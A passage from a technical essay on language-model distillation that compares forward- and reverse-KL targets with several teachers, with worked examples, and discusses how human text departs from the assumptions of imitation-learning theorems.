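Surprisingly, a student can learn something even from a teacher at a temperature of 4, which writes gibberish. But a developer who has the teacher can lower its temperature. The top row is closer to ordinary practice. The smaller student there probably cannot represent its teacher, so the advantage of the on-policy methods in that row may come more from this misspecification than from noise.

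### Two kinds of distillation, two targets

If a single teacher is realizable, forward and reverse KL have the same best solution, which is a perfect copy. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, point out that this changes when a student learns from several teachers. They associate SFT with forward KL and on-policy distillation with reverse KL. If teacher $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives the answer $y$ a probability of $p_i(y)$, the student that minimizes the average divergence is

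$$\pi_F(y) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(y) \quad\text{for forward KL,}\qquad \pi_R(y) \propto \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i} \quad\text{for reverse KL.}$$

The first is an arithmetic average and the second a geometric one. The result may also matter with a single teacher, because training often keeps the student close to its original version, which then acts as a second teacher.

In their main example there are ten possible answers, one of which is right. An expert with weight 0.9 gives the right answer a probability of 99%. The second teacher has weight 0.1, and both spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong answers. The formulas give these probabilities of a right answer:

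| Second teacher's probability for the right answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (it has no idea) | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| $10^{-20}$ | 89.1% | 38.5% |

Reverse KL reduces the damage from a teacher that spreads its probability almost evenly, which might explain why on-policy distillation tends to preserve earlier skills better than SFT. However, a confidently wrong teacher does more damage under reverse KL, because teachers' probabilities are averaged geometrically and one extremely small probability can outweigh a large one.

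With reverse KL over whole answers, the student can also stop favoring the expert's preferred first token when answers are long. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the expert picks the right first token 99% of the time. After the right token, the expert gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, but after the wrong one it chooses each later token at random. A second teacher, with weight 0.1, always chooses at random. Under forward KL, the student picks the right first token 94% of the time at any length. Under reverse KL, it does so 85% of the time for 40-token answers and only 11% for 100-token answers. The geometric average favors answers to which both teachers give similar probabilities, and there are many of these after the wrong token.

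Di and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why on-policy distillation becomes unstable on long texts. But it does not apply to the most common form of the method, which treats the prefixes as fixed and fits each token separately. The first token would then depend only on the teachers' probabilities for that token, whatever the text's length. Liu and colleagues showed that a student can also learn the reverse-KL solution from the teacher's rollouts, so the choice of target does not depend on whether the student or the teacher generates the text.

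### Which assumptions human text breaks

Human writers are not deterministic, since two people will continue the same sentence differently. This matters least, because the version of the theorem for nondeterministic experts still has no factor for length if $R$ is fixed.

Realizability also fails, because no network of practical size can reproduce the true probability of every next word. Rohatgi and colleagues give the distribution of all text on the internet as an example of something a model of limited capacity cannot represent. Writers' private knowledge, such as how a story ends, doesn't cause this failure, since each next word still has a definite probability when averaged over all writers. The harm depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones over a whole text, which nobody can measure directly because the true probabilities are unknown. Larger models narrow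 the gap per token, but more of it accumulates in longer texts.

Whether human text is noisy depends on what the model is for. Sriraman and colleagues count typos and inconsistencies as noise. But if the aim is to predict what people write, a typo is part of the expert's behavior, and it becomes noise only when a developer wants the model to write better than its sources. Even then, most human text is far from the worst case, because a writer who misspells a word usually finishes the sentence sensibly, which shows the model how to continue after an error. A wrong step early in a proof is closer to the worst case, since everything after it may be worthless.

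The online methods in these theorems can't repair any of this during ordinary pre-training, because nobody can query the authors of a corpus.
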